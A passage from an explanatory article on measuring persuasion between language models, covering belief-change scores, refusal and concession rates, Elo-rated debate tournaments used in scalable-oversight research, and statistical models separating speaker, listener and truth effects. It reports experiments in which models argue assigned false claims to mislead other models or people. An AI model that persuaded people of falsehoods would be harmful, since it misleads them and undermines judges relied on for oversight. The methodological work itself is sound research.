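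A high rating can mislead when the listener rates a claim's usefulness instead of its truth. As a listener, Llama-3.3-70B completely supported the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, explaining that the claim could be a funny way to start a lesson about digestion.

Speakers can also drift from the assigned claim. In one conversation, Claude 3 Haiku was supposed to defend a false claim to Llama-3.3-70B but gradually took up Llama's objections. Llama reported rising agreement because the two now shared a view, though not the assigned one. Its rating dropped sharply when the final prompt restated the claim. Average ratings on false claims fell at this step for every speaker. Bozdag and colleagues also attribute Haiku's unexpectedly high effectiveness on false claims to this drift, so a speaker can gain points by giving up its position. Restating the claim before the final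 rating, as they do, removes some of this error, and checking the transcripts for changes of side would catch more.

### Repeated readings and both sides of a topic

The opening rating is measured only once, so an unusual rating distorts every score calculated from it. Bozdag and colleagues asked five listener models to rate each opinion claim five more times. Four gave steady ratings, with average standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.12 points, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.49. However, the original opening rating matched the most common of the five repeats in only 57–75% of cases for the four steady models, and in 16% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model can therefore give consistent ratings when asked repeatedly, yet give a different one at the start of the conversation.

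Taking more readings of the listener's stance reduces this error. If the readings vary independently with standard deviation σ, the difference between one reading before the conversation and one after it has a standard deviation of about 1.41σ. Averaging three readings before and three after reduces this to 0.82σ. For a listener as unsteady as Llama-3.1-8B, with σ at 0.49, the standard deviation would fall from 0.69 points to 0.40. More readings can't correct the error that arises when a listener is consistently unclear about what it is rating.

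Researchers can also have each speaker argue both sides of every topic to each listener. A language model keeps no memory of one conversation when it starts another, so the same listener can hear the case for a claim and the case against it from the same starting point. With a human listener, the first conversation would affect the second.

Suppose a listener starts at 4 on a seven-point scale. It ends at 5.5 when the speaker argues for the claim and at 3.5 when the speaker argues against it. The two changes can be combined in two ways:

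speaker's pull = (rating after the case for − rating after the case against) ÷ 2 = (5.5 − 3.5) ÷ 2 = 1.0

listener's lean = (average of the two final ratings) − starting rating = 4.5 − 4 = 0.5

The speaker moves the listener by about one point in whichever direction it argues, and the listener also shifts half a point towards the claim whichever side the speaker takes. If only the supporting side had been tested, the speaker would have appeared to move the listener by 1.5 points. The half-point shift may reflect what the listener already believes, or the claim may be easier to defend than to attack. These two ratings aren't enough to tell which.

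Arguing both sides also balances out the effect of the speaker's own opinions. Bozdag and colleagues asked each speaker for its view of the claims and found that most speakers were more effective when they agreed with the claim they had to defend, whether it was an opinion or a false claim. The likely explanation is that a speaker finds better arguments for a view it holds. Another is that models trained on similar text tend to find the same claims plausible, so listeners more readily accept the claims the speaker agrees with. Either way, a speaker assigned mostly claims it agrees with will look more persuasive than it is.

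### Belief change as a distance

A rating reduces the listener's belief to one number. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Saumya Roy instead uses the probabilities that the listener gives to each possible answer. The listener answers five questions about a statement, such as whether it is true, whether it is false, and how strongly the listener agrees. Roy converts the probabilities into a score for each question, and the five scores, rescaled to add up to 1, represent the listener's belief before the argument (P) and after it (Q). The persuasion score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

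D = ½ × (sum of P × log(P ÷ M)) + ½ × (sum of Q × log(Q ÷ M))

M is the average of P and Q, and each sum runs over the five questions. D is 0 if the belief doesn't change and grows as the two distributions move apart. Because D is calculated from probabilities instead of one sampled answer, it can detect a drop in the listener's confidence even when its most likely answer stays the same.

Swapping P and Q leaves D the same, so the score measures the size of a change but not its direction. A listener that comes to believe a statement can get the same score as one that comes to reject it. An earlier benchmark that Roy describes avoids this by adding a plus sign if the belief rose and a minus sign if it fell. Roy was mainly interested in how much beliefs changed and left the sign out. A speaker that argued for a statement and drove the listener away from it would therefore count as persuasive,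 whereas Bozdag and colleagues' formula would give it a negative score. Roy gave each speaker an invented person to play and a topic drawn from tweets about the war between Russia and Ukraine, but let it choose whether to support or oppose the statement, so the speakers weren't strictly assigned a claim.

Roy tested nine models as both speakers and listeners. Mistral-Nemo was the most effective speaker, with an average score of about 0.15, and Phi-3-mini ranked third. They were also the two most easily persuaded listeners, with Phi-3-mini averaging about 0.25. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was hard to persuade, scoring 0.04 as a listener, and ranked fifth as a speaker. Roy concludes that the flexibility that makes a model persuasive also makes it easy to persuade.

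The full rankings support a weaker claim. Llama-3.1-8B was the second most effective speaker and the third most resistant listener, and Qwen1.5-7B was the least effective speaker but the third easiest to persuade. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between persuading others and being persuaded is only about 0.22, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. The result for o4-mini, which persuaded best and was persuaded least, goes against this positive correlation.

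The experiment also has no control in which the listener reads a text of similar length that makes no argument. The arguments were hundreds of words long, and adding that much text to a prompt can shift a model's probabilities on its own. So Phi-3-mini may be easy to persuade, or its probabilities may shift with any text placed before the question.

### Opinions have no right answer

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so accuracy can't distort the score. This makes them useful for comparing how well speakers argue, especially if every speaker argues both sides to the same listeners. But it also makes a listener's score harder to interpret. A listener that moves two points towards banning private cars might have heard a consideration it had overlooked, or it might agree with whoever spoke last, and there is no reference answer to help distinguish the two.

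Reversing the speaker's side helps test whether the listener's final opinion is reliable. If a listener moves strongly towards the claim when the speaker supports it and strongly away when the speaker opposes it, its final opinion depends mostly on which speaker it met. That is a reason not to rely on its opinion after one conversation, but it doesn't show that either shift was a mistake. Some questions have good arguments on both sides, and a listener that hears only one side should shift somewhat towards it.

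### False claims and refusals

A false claim has a reference answer, so any movement towards the claim is a mistake by the listener. But a high score can arise because the speaker argues well or because the listener does not know the right answer. The score also depends on how willing the speaker is to argue for something false, which varies between models and claims.

Holding the listener and the claims fixed deals with the listener's knowledge when researchers compare speakers, but it doesn't deal with refusals. Suppose two speakers each receive the same 100 false claims. Speaker A argues for all of them, while Speaker B declines to argue for 40:

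| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 0 | 40 |
| Listeners convinced | 50 | 36 |
| Success over all 100 claims | 50% | 36% |
| Success over the claims it argued | 50% | 60% |
| Success over the 60 claims both argued | 65% | 60% |

Speaker B looks much worse than A if researchers count refusals as failures and better if they leave them out. On the 60 claims that both speakers argued, A is slightly ahead, because in this example B refused the claims hardest to defend. The success rate over all the claims measures risk, meaning how often the model would mislead a listener if asked to. The success rate over the shared claims is closer to a measure of skill. If a study publishes one percentage and no refusal rate, readers cannot tell which of these it is.

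Bozdag and colleagues report that over 96% of conversations about opinions and 99% of those about false claims ran successfully, with Claude 3 Haiku failing most often as a speaker. The failures include both refusals and replies in the wrong format, so the combined figure doesn't show how often models refused. There were too few failures to have changed the averages much.

A speaker can also concede partway through an argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measures this with human listeners. Models conceded in 8.0% of conversations when assigned a false claim and in 1 of 1,467 when assigned the truth. When listeners started out disagreeing with the model, it persuaded them 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% if it conceded.

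Nearly half of all concessions came from one question about a sourdough starter that doubles every day. The model had to argue that the starter would reach half its 10-day size on day 5. The correct answer is day 9, and the model conceded in 54% of those conversations. A speaker's measured willingness to defend falsehoods can therefore depend heavily on a few claims that are easy to disprove, so researchers should publish concession rates for each claim.

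Concessions should be treated differently from refusals. A refusal in the first message depends on the speaker and the claim, since the listener has not yet responded, but a speaker may concede because the listener argued back well. Excluding conversations that ended in concession would remove many in which the listener resisted hardest, making the speaker look more persuasive than it was. These conversations should stay in the average unchanged, with their number reported beside it.

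Some researchers try to prevent refusals through the prompt. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), the speaker must argue only its assigned position, "without declining, hedging, or providing neutral overviews." *Reasoning or Rambling?* instructs the speaker to assume that the answer is completely true. Such instructions make scores easier to compare, but the scores then reflect what a model can do under pressure to comply, and the same model might refuse an ordinary request. The instructions also may not work equally well on every model, so researchers still need to measure the refusal rate.

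*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues for measuring a model's willingness to persuade by counting how often it tries. It argues that a failed attempt can still create doubt or influence people whom the test never considered, and that simulated listeners can't reliably stand in for human beliefs. The second objection has less force in a study of how models influence each other, because the listener is then what is being studied and not a substitute for a person. But a count of attempts can't show which of two willing speakers is more persuasive, so a study of false claims needs to report both how often each speaker argued and how much its listeners' beliefs changed when it did.

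## Debates with assigned sides before a judge

When a single speaker argues an assigned claim, only the listener can raise objections. A debate adds an opponent who defends the other side, and a judge decides who wins. An easily persuaded judge gives neither debater an advantage, and each debate has one winner and one loser.

Later tournaments between language models build on a design by Khan and colleagues, in which two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The judge sees a question about the story and two possible answers, but not the story. One answer is correct, and the other is the most tempting of the wrong ones. Each debater defends one answer for three rounds. They write at the same time, so each can respond only to what its opponent wrote in earlier rounds. Both can quote the story, and a program marks a quotation as verified if those exact words appear in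 the text. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. The debaters' instructions differ only in which answer to defend, and they don't reveal which one is correct.

### Win rates and the side swap

A debater's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks its side, depends partly on which answers it is assigned to defend. A debater that defends the correct answer more often than its opponent will look more persuasive, just as a more accurate model does in open discussion.

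Khan and colleagues run every question twice, with the debaters swapping sides, and average each debater's two win rates. They define a debater as more persuasive than its opponent if its average is above 50%. The swap cancels advantages that belong to an answer, such as being correct, having an unusually good supporting quotation or matching the judge's initial leaning, because each debater benefits once. Calculating the average doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, so researchers can use it on questions that nobody has answered yet.

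If the judge picks the same answer before and after the debaters swap sides, each debater gets one win. Only questions that one debater wins from both sides therefore show a difference between them.

### Speaking order and length

Model judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the transcript. Khan and colleagues have the judge read each debate twice, swapping the debaters' positions on the page the second time. The debaters' instructions never mention the labels A and B or the opponent's name, so the arguments still make sense after the swap. With both swaps, each pair of debaters receives four verdicts per question. GPT-4-Turbo, their strongest model judge, sometimes reversed its verdict when the order changed while remaining more than 98% confident.

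Swapping the debaters' positions on the page works only if they wrote at the same time. In a turn-by-turn debate, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument and also speaks last. Studies disagree about how much this matters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between simultaneous and turn-by-turn debates. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that the second speaker won far more than half of the turn-by-turn debates in five of six pairings.

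These results can both be right, because accuracy does not reveal an order effect when the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second. If the correct answer wins 79% of debates when its defender speaks second and 54% when its defender speaks first, the judge's accuracy is 66.5% and the second speaker wins 62.5% of the debates. Order alone may not explain the advantage that Carro and colleagues measured. Their first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge with views opposed to its own, and often switched sides to suit that judge. The second speaker then had to take the other side, which was often the one that matched the first speaker's own views. Since the actual judge had instructions to be objective, the second speaker may have won partly because it had the more appealing side.

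Judges also favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each wrote arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the ratings rose with length. In earlier results, one method of improving arguments had also made them longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the higher win rate came from quality or word count. They then asked for about 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. If too few drafts met the limits, they shortened the long ones.

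### Turning win rates into ratings

A win rate describes one pair of debaters. To place many debaters on one scale, Khan and colleagues give each a rating, E, and choose the ratings so that they predict the win rates as closely as possible:

predicted win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%. A gap of 100 points predicts 64% for the stronger debater, 200 points predicts 76% and 400 points predicts 91%. The formula depends only on the gap, so the researchers set one debater's rating to zero and measure the others from there. The formula's constant of 400 is a convention from chess. If it were 500, a 64% win rate would mean a gap of 125 points, so ratings from studies that use different constants need converting before comparison.

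The same formula turns a win rate into a gap:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate ÷ loss rate)

Suppose a debater wins 80% of its debates when it defends the correct answer and 48% when it defends the wrong one. Its average win rate is 64%, which puts it about 100 Elo points above its opponent (400 × log₁₀(0.64 ÷ 0.36)).

This single rating doesn't show how much the truth helped. To find out, Khan and colleagues treat each debater as two players, one that always defends correct answers and one that always defends wrong ones, and rate them separately. The truth advantage is the gap between a debater's two ratings. With debater 1 as the stronger of the pair, the example gives two equations:

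E₁(correct) − E₂(wrong) = 400 × log₁₀(0.80 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 241

E₁(wrong) − E₂(correct) = 400 × log₁₀(0.48 ÷ 0.52) ≈ −14

Half their sum is the average rating gap between the two debaters, about 113 points. Half their difference is the average truth advantage, about 127 points. The truth advantage is larger than the rating gap, so the weaker debater wins 52% of the time when it has the correct answer.

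The average gap is 113 here, compared with 100 before, because the formula isn't linear. A given change in win rate corresponds to more rating points near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going up from 64% to 80% takes about 141 points, while going down from 64% to 48% takes only 114. Averaging the win rates before converting them therefore gives a smaller gap than converting each rate and then averaging.

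Debates between two different models aren't enough to determine each one's truth advantage. The results fix the sum of the two advantages at about 255 points, but any division of that sum fits them equally well. For example, one model could be equally persuasive on either side while the other gains about 255 points from arguing the true side. Adding a third model that debates both of them determines each advantage, as do debates between two copies of the same model.

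### A tournament with 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters wrote a single draft of each argument. Others wrote up to 32, and another model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. Others revised a draft after receiving criticism. The researchers ran a Swiss tournament, which matches players with similar scores in each round. It took 40 pairings over four rounds, compared with 190 for a full round robin. Each pair debated 291 questions from both sides, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

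The choice of model had the largest effect on persuasiveness. The GPT-4-Turbo versions that picked from 8, 16 and 32 drafts took the top three places, and the five GPT-3.5-Turbo versions took the bottom five. But the method of producing arguments could matter more than the model. Claude 2.1 ranked fourth when it picked from 16 drafts, while GPT-4-Turbo with a single draft ranked eleventh. Each rating therefore applies to a model and method together.

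The results can also be used to check whether a single rating per debater is enough to predict win rates. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 37.9% of its debates against Claude 1.3 when it chose from eight drafts and 34.5% when it chose from four. These rates put the two versions about 86 and 111 rating points below Claude 1.3, so the eight-draft version should be about 26 points ahead of the four-draft version and beat it 54% of the time. It won 55.6% of their debates. Ratings may predict results less well for other groups of three debaters, particularly if one debater's style is unusually effective against another's.

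Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Kenton and colleagues found that it increased only slightly with rating on tasks in which the judge couldn't see the source text, and found no clear trend on tasks in which the judge had all the information.

A truth advantage can also come from a debater's reluctance to argue for something false. The models in these studies were trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, even when told not to. The researchers revised the prompts to reduce this and used tempting wrong answers, which are easier to defend. Concessions can have a large effect on the ratings. If two equally good debaters have a truth advantage of 127 points and one starts to concede 30% of the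 debates in which it has the wrong answer, the average truth advantage rises to about 170 points, although the arguments it does make are as good as before.

The truth advantage also depends on whether debaters can quote the story. With GPT-4-Turbo in both roles, judges were less accurate when debaters could make arguments but not quote, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote. The truth advantage therefore reflects both the debater and how well the debate's rules expose false claims.

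### When the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues ran a tournament on a wider range of tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of which chose the best of four drafts. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, without seeing its opponent's. On some tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read, as in the original design. On others, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

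All five debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct side. The overall ratings were further apart when the article was hidden from the judge, with stronger models doing better, and closer together when the judge saw everything. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges that can't check the source depend more on what the debaters write. A judge that can work out the answer alone has less need to read the arguments closely.

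Averaging each debater's results over both sides adds to this effect. Suppose the two debaters in the earlier example keep their average gap of 113 points, but the truth advantage grows from 127 to 400 because the judge usually knows the answer. The stronger debater now wins 95% of debates on the correct side and 16% on the wrong side. The average is 56%, which converts to an overall rating gap of only 39 points, about a third of the actual difference in skill. Kenton and colleagues found that defending the truth was especially advantageous on the tasks where the judge saw everything, which is where this compression would be strongest. Rating the two sides separately would make the compression visible.

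The number of debates also limits how finely the ratings can separate debaters. Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 debates for the tournament. If these were spread evenly over the ten possible pairings, each pairing would have had about 51, and a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or nearly 50 rating points. Dividing the debates by task type increases the uncertainty.

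### Defending a side the debater believes

Swapping sides gives each debater the correct answer equally often, but a debater may also argue better for an answer it believes. Belief and correctness differ whenever the debater is mistaken. The table shows how the two can combine on one question when debaters A and B exchange sides:

| What the debaters believe | A defends the correct answer, B the wrong one | A defends the wrong answer, B the correct one |
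|---|---|---|
| Both believe the correct answer | Only A argues for its belief | Only B argues for its belief |
| A believes the correct answer, B the wrong one | Both argue for their beliefs | Neither argues for its belief |
| Both believe the wrong answer | Only B argues for its belief | Only A argues for its belief |

Each debater argues once for its belief and once against it, so neither gets the easier side more often. However, belief can still decide either debate, and it can affect one debater more than the other. A model that argues equally well for any position will have an advantage over one that argues badly against its own view. The average win rate then reflects how well each debater argues against its belief as well as for it.

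The measured truth advantage also includes an effect of belief, because an accurate model usually believes the correct answer. Suppose arguing for the correct answer is worth 50 rating points, and believing the side one argues for is worth another 100. A model that believes the correct answer to 95% of the questions has a truth advantage of about 140 points (50 + 100 × (0.95 − 0.05)). A model that believes it on 65% has an advantage of about 80 (50 + 100 × (0.65 − 0.35)). Arguing for the correct answer helps both models equally, but the first appears to benefit from it much more.

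In practice, a debater's belief is often true. When Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer the questions directly, it chose correctly on 88% of those with an article, 84% of those without and 71% of those with images. Judges were more accurate in debates where the model's own answer was right than in those where it was wrong. This would happen if debaters were more persuasive when arguing for what they believe, since when the model was wrong, the debater assigned the false answer was the one arguing for its belief. But questions that a strong model gets wrong are also harder than average, which could lower judges' accuracy even if belief had no effect.

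Carro and colleagues used moral and other subjective questions with no correct answer, so that truth could not affect the comparison. They began with 300 questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked four models each question several times, took each model's most common answer as its belief, and repeated the test with reworded questions. They discarded any question that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

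The four models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They were newer than the debaters in the two earlier tournaments, but developers have since replaced them with stronger models. Every model debated every other on both sides of each question, for three rounds with about 200 words per turn, and was told not to concede. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged every debate. In the simultaneous format, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude Sonnet 4 had 13, and the other two were below zero. The 98-point gap means o3 should beat Claude Sonnet 4 about 64% of the time.

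Carro and colleagues then split each model's rating by whether it was arguing for or against its own belief. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for it. The size of the gap differed between models and didn't consistently shrink as overall ratings rose. It also varied with the debate format. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse when it argued against its belief in simultaneous debates, but the difference was relatively small in turn-by-turn debates. Bozdag and colleagues similarly found that most speakers persuade a listener more effectively when they agree with the claim.

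It is less clear that believing a position made the models argue better for it. Carro and colleagues report that the models consistently ranked some moral rules above others, which suggests that the four often shared the same beliefs. The judge may have shared them too, so the higher rating could come from its own leaning. The verdicts in simultaneous debates support this possibility, since the judge chose the same side in an average of 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on each question, whichever models were arguing.

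In a separate comparison, Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that one model had written about the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat generally preferred the arguments against the model's belief and rated them clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues call this paradoxical and suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may lead to more elaborate arguments. There is no paradox if the judge in the debates was partly voting for its own opinion. But an argument can be clear and relevant without being convincing, so the comparison doesn't rule out a real effect of belief on persuasion.

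A better test would include many questions on which the debaters hold opposite beliefs and record the judge's view before the debate. Researchers could then compare debaters arguing for and against their beliefs, with the judge's starting view held constant. Without that information, the split ratings show that the models won more often on the side they believed, but not why.

### One judge and one set of opponents

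After the 20-debater tournament, Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to two other judges. The arguments and opponents didn't change, so any difference in the results comes from the judges. The table shows the first debater's average win rate in two of the matches, with the equivalent rating gap in brackets:

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judges | Claude 2.1 judges | GPT-3.5-Turbo judges |
|---|---|---|---|
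| Claude 2.1 (16 critiques) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (one draft) | 86.5% (+323) | 78.7% (+227) | 70.5% (+151) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16 drafts) against Claude 2.1 (one draft) | 42.3% (−54) | 49.7% (−2) | 52.7% (+19) |

The three judges agree on the winner of the first match, but the rating gap is more than twice as large when GPT-4-Turbo judges as when GPT-3.5-Turbo does. Khan and colleagues found more generally that stronger judges spread debaters over a wider range of ratings. A 150-point gap under a weak judge can therefore reflect the same difference between debaters as a 300-point gap under a strong one. In the second match, the winner depends on the judge.

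Some debaters' arguments were also selected to suit a particular judge, because GPT-4-Turbo picked the best drafts. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts ranked fourth when GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged, and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues attribute such drops to the mismatch between the model that chose the drafts and the judge. The rating under GPT-4-Turbo therefore partly measured how well the debater's arguments suited that model. The same groups of debaters took the top three and bottom four places under all three judges, so large differences were more robust than small ones.

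Judges may also favour debaters from their own family of models. Kenton and colleagues noticed that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that the judges preferred text from related models. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in their tournament. Kenton and colleagues also found that Gemma 7B did relatively better when the weaker Gemini model was the judge.

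Debates also produced a larger truth advantage with human judges than with model judges. In a debate between two copies of the same model, the correct side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy, so accuracy converts directly into a truth advantage. When GPT-4-Turbo debaters chose from 16 drafts, model judges were 76% accurate, a truth advantage of about 200 points, and human judges were 88% accurate, an advantage of about 346 points. Some of the difference comes from how well the judges could answer without reading a debate, since humans got 60% of the questions right that way and the model judge got 48%.

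Human judges may also rank debaters differently than model judges do. Model judges gave Claude 2.1 a rating of 79 when it chose from four drafts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo a rating of −60 when it chose from 16. Yet human judges reached very similar accuracy whether they judged debates between copies of Claude 2.1 or copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that humans and models differ in what persuades them. The evidence is indirect, because the human judges never saw the two models debate each other.

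A debater's rating also depends on its opponents. Suppose a debater beats each of two equally strong opponents 60% of the time, which puts it about 70 points ahead of them. Then a newcomer joins. It wins half its debates against those two but beats the first debater 70% of the time, perhaps because it is good at exposing one habit in that debater's arguments. Fitting all four ratings together reduces the first debater's lead over the original two from 70 points to about 17, although its record against them hasn't changed. The choice of opponents matters more in the Swiss tournament, where each of the 20 debaters met only four others.

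For the same reason, ratings from different tournaments can't be compared. GPT-4-Turbo's rating of 141, with 16 drafts, is its lead over single-draft Claude 2.1 in debates about short stories. The rating of 108 for o3 in turn-by-turn debates is its lead over the average of four newer models on moral questions, before a different judge. To put both ratings on one scale, the two models would have to debate the same questions before the same judge, either against each other or against shared opponents.

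## Statistical models that estimate speaker, listener and truth effects together

A debate rating describes a speaker before one judge, and a crossed grid averages over cases in which the speaker was right or wrong. A logistic regression can estimate speaker, listener and truth effects at once. It predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a sum of terms. Here, the outcome is whether a listener adopts the answer that a speaker defends:

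log-odds of adoption = P − R + (T × c) + D

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of adoption divided by the chance of no adoption. A value of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%.

P is the speaker's persuasiveness, and R is the listener's resistance, the opposite of susceptibility. T is the truth effect, or how much being right helps a speaker. Because c is +½ when the speaker's answer is right and −½ when it is wrong, P is the speaker's average persuasiveness across the two cases. D is the question's difficulty, which is higher when listeners are unsure of the answer and change it easily.

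Suppose P is 0.4, R is 0.6, T is 1.2 and D is 0.2. If the speaker is right, the log-odds that the listener adopts its answer are 0.6, which is a probability of 65%. If the speaker is wrong, they are −0.6, or 35%. Adding 1 to every speaker's P and every listener's R would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the values have meaning only relative to one another. Researchers therefore fix the averages of R and D at zero.

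As written, the equation also includes answer changes that would have happened without a message. Researchers can account for these by adding results from a matched control, leaving P and T out of the equation for those results, and giving each listener a separate term for how often it changes its answer without a message.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) uses a similar regression for people who took a quiz while Claude or another person tried to influence their answers. The regression predicts whether a participant followed the persuader's advice from the type of persuader, whether the advice was truthful or deceptive, and how often people got the question right alone. It also includes a separate term for each participant and each question. Truthful advice could help little on easy questions, so without these controls, differences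 between questions could have been mistaken for differences in persuasion.

### What the data must contain

Even with thousands of results, some of the terms may be impossible to tell apart. Each separation needs a particular kind of evidence:

| To separate | The data must include |
|---|---|
| Speaker from listener | Each speaker with several listeners, and each listener with several speakers |
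| Speaker from truth | Each speaker defending right answers and wrong ones |
| Truth from question | Both answers to the same question, defended before comparable listeners |

Suppose speakers X and Y defend their own answers to similar questions before the same listeners. Y is right in half of its disagreements, and listeners adopt its answer 70% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. X is right in every disagreement, and listeners adopt its answer 80% of the time. If being right helps both speakers equally, X has a P of 0.76 and Y has a P of 0.22. But X never defends a wrong answer, so there is no data on how often listeners would adopt one. If they would do so less than 28% of the time, X would be less persuasive than Y on average.

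Now suppose X has 400 disagreements and is right in 95% of them. The estimate of its persuasiveness apart from truth depends on the 20 cases where it is wrong. X ranks above Y if listeners adopt its answer in six of those cases and below Y if they adopt it in five, so changing the outcome of one disagreement in 400 reverses the ranking.

Yes-or-no questions add another difficulty when speakers defend their own answers. The speaker is right exactly when the listener is wrong, so T also includes any difference between listeners with right answers and listeners with wrong ones.

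If every speaker argues for both answers to every question before every listener, c is +½ in half of the results for each speaker, listener and question, and −½ in the other half. A speaker then can't look persuasive because it was right more often. In some runs the listener will already hold the assigned answer, so the regression needs a term for the listener's starting answer. Otherwise, T will include what listeners knew before the speaker wrote anything.

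Carro and colleagues found that debaters did better when they argued for what they believed. A statistical model could estimate this effect by including a term for belief alongside the one for truth. But if a speaker answers 95% of the questions correctly, its beliefs match the truth on those questions. Only the other 5% can show whether truth or belief helped it, even if it argues both sides of every question.

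### Speakers that need to be right

The equation so far gives every speaker the same benefit from being right. Researchers can relax this by replacing T with T + U, where U is the difference between one speaker's truth effect and the average. Statisticians call this a speaker-by-truth interaction. The two speakers below have the same P but different truth effects, and they face a listener and a question of average resistance and difficulty:

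| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness, P | 0 | 0 |
| Truth effect, T + U | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Answer adopted when right | 55% | 77% |
| Answer adopted when wrong | 45% | 23% |

Both speakers average 50%, but A is nearly as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. A may rely on a confident tone or on length, which help right and wrong answers alike. B may lay out steps that the listener can check, so it loses the argument when it makes an error. In open discussion, if both speakers were right in 90% of their disagreements, listeners would adopt B's answer 71% of the time and A's 54%. A researcher who saw only those two figures would call B the more persuasive speaker, but A would do more damage if someone instructed it to mislead.

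B's large truth effect may also come from conceding or hedging when it is assigned a false answer, so researchers need concession rates to interpret the interaction.

Estimating U takes more data, because it requires enough right and wrong cases from each speaker. In the earlier example, X's few wrong answers would have to determine both its P and its U. One remedy is to treat the speakers' U values as draws from a common distribution, which pulls estimates based on few cases towards the average. The estimate for X would then depend partly on how the other speakers behaved.

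### Home advantage

Sports statisticians have long had to separate a team's strength from the benefit of playing at home. The standard model for such contests, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each team a strength, π. The chance that team i beats team j is its share of their combined strength:

chance that i wins = π(i) ÷ (π(i) + π(j))

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe an extension that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. It multiplies the home team's strength by a number, γ, that is the same for every team. In log-odds, this becomes

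log-odds that home team i wins = log π(i) − log π(j) + log γ

In a debate with assigned sides, the opponent's strength replaces the listener's resistance in the model, and being assigned the correct answer acts like a home advantage. Swapping sides lets each debater argue for the correct answer once. The Elo formula is the same model in different units, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 rating points.

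Butler and Whelan also describe a version in which home advantage differs between teams. It treats each team as two competitors, one at home and one away, just as Khan and colleagues rate each debater separately on correct and incorrect answers. Butler and Whelan note that a single home advantage often fits the data, though possibly because there are too few games to show that it varies between teams.

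Letting the truth effect vary with a speaker's strength is a compromise between one effect for everyone and a separate one for each speaker. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, treats order effects this way, so the benefit of a favourable order, such as playing at home, can grow with a competitor's strength. He developed the model for tournament chess and applied it to the US Chess Open from 2006 to 2019. It could suit debate tournaments like Khan and colleagues', in which higher-rated debaters gained more from having the correct answer.

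A speaker who has only 12 right answers to defend and wins all 12 times has no finite estimate, because the best-fitting log-odds are infinite. Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 proof that, in the basic model, the estimated strengths are finite only if, however the teams are split into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rank language models by their research proposals. They decided in advance that, for near-total wins, they would interpret the order of the models and treat the sizes of the gaps only as a diagnostic.

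### Actor, partner and relationship effects

Psychologists faced a similar problem with judgments that people make about each other. If Debby finds Alan intelligent, she may think well of everyone, everyone may think well of Alan, or she may see something in him that others don't. Kenny and La Voie developed the social relations model for such cases in the late 1970s, as Kenny (2021) recounts. It splits each judgment into four parts:

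judgment = overall average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect

*The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) defines the actor as the person who provides the measurement. In a persuasion experiment this is the listener, whose answer the researcher records. The actor effect is therefore the listener's susceptibility, and the partner effect is the speaker's persuasiveness. The relationship effect is how much more a listener moves for a particular speaker than those two effects predict. In the sarcasm grid, it was about −0.13 for Qwen 72B listening to Llama 70B. The logistic equation has no relationship term, but researchers can add one for each speaker-listener pair.

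According to Back and Kenny, researchers need at least two observations of a pair to distinguish a relationship effect from chance. Ten runs on the same text could meet this requirement, but they would show only that the listener reacts consistently to that text. To learn whether the relationship effect holds across a whole task, researchers need results from different texts.

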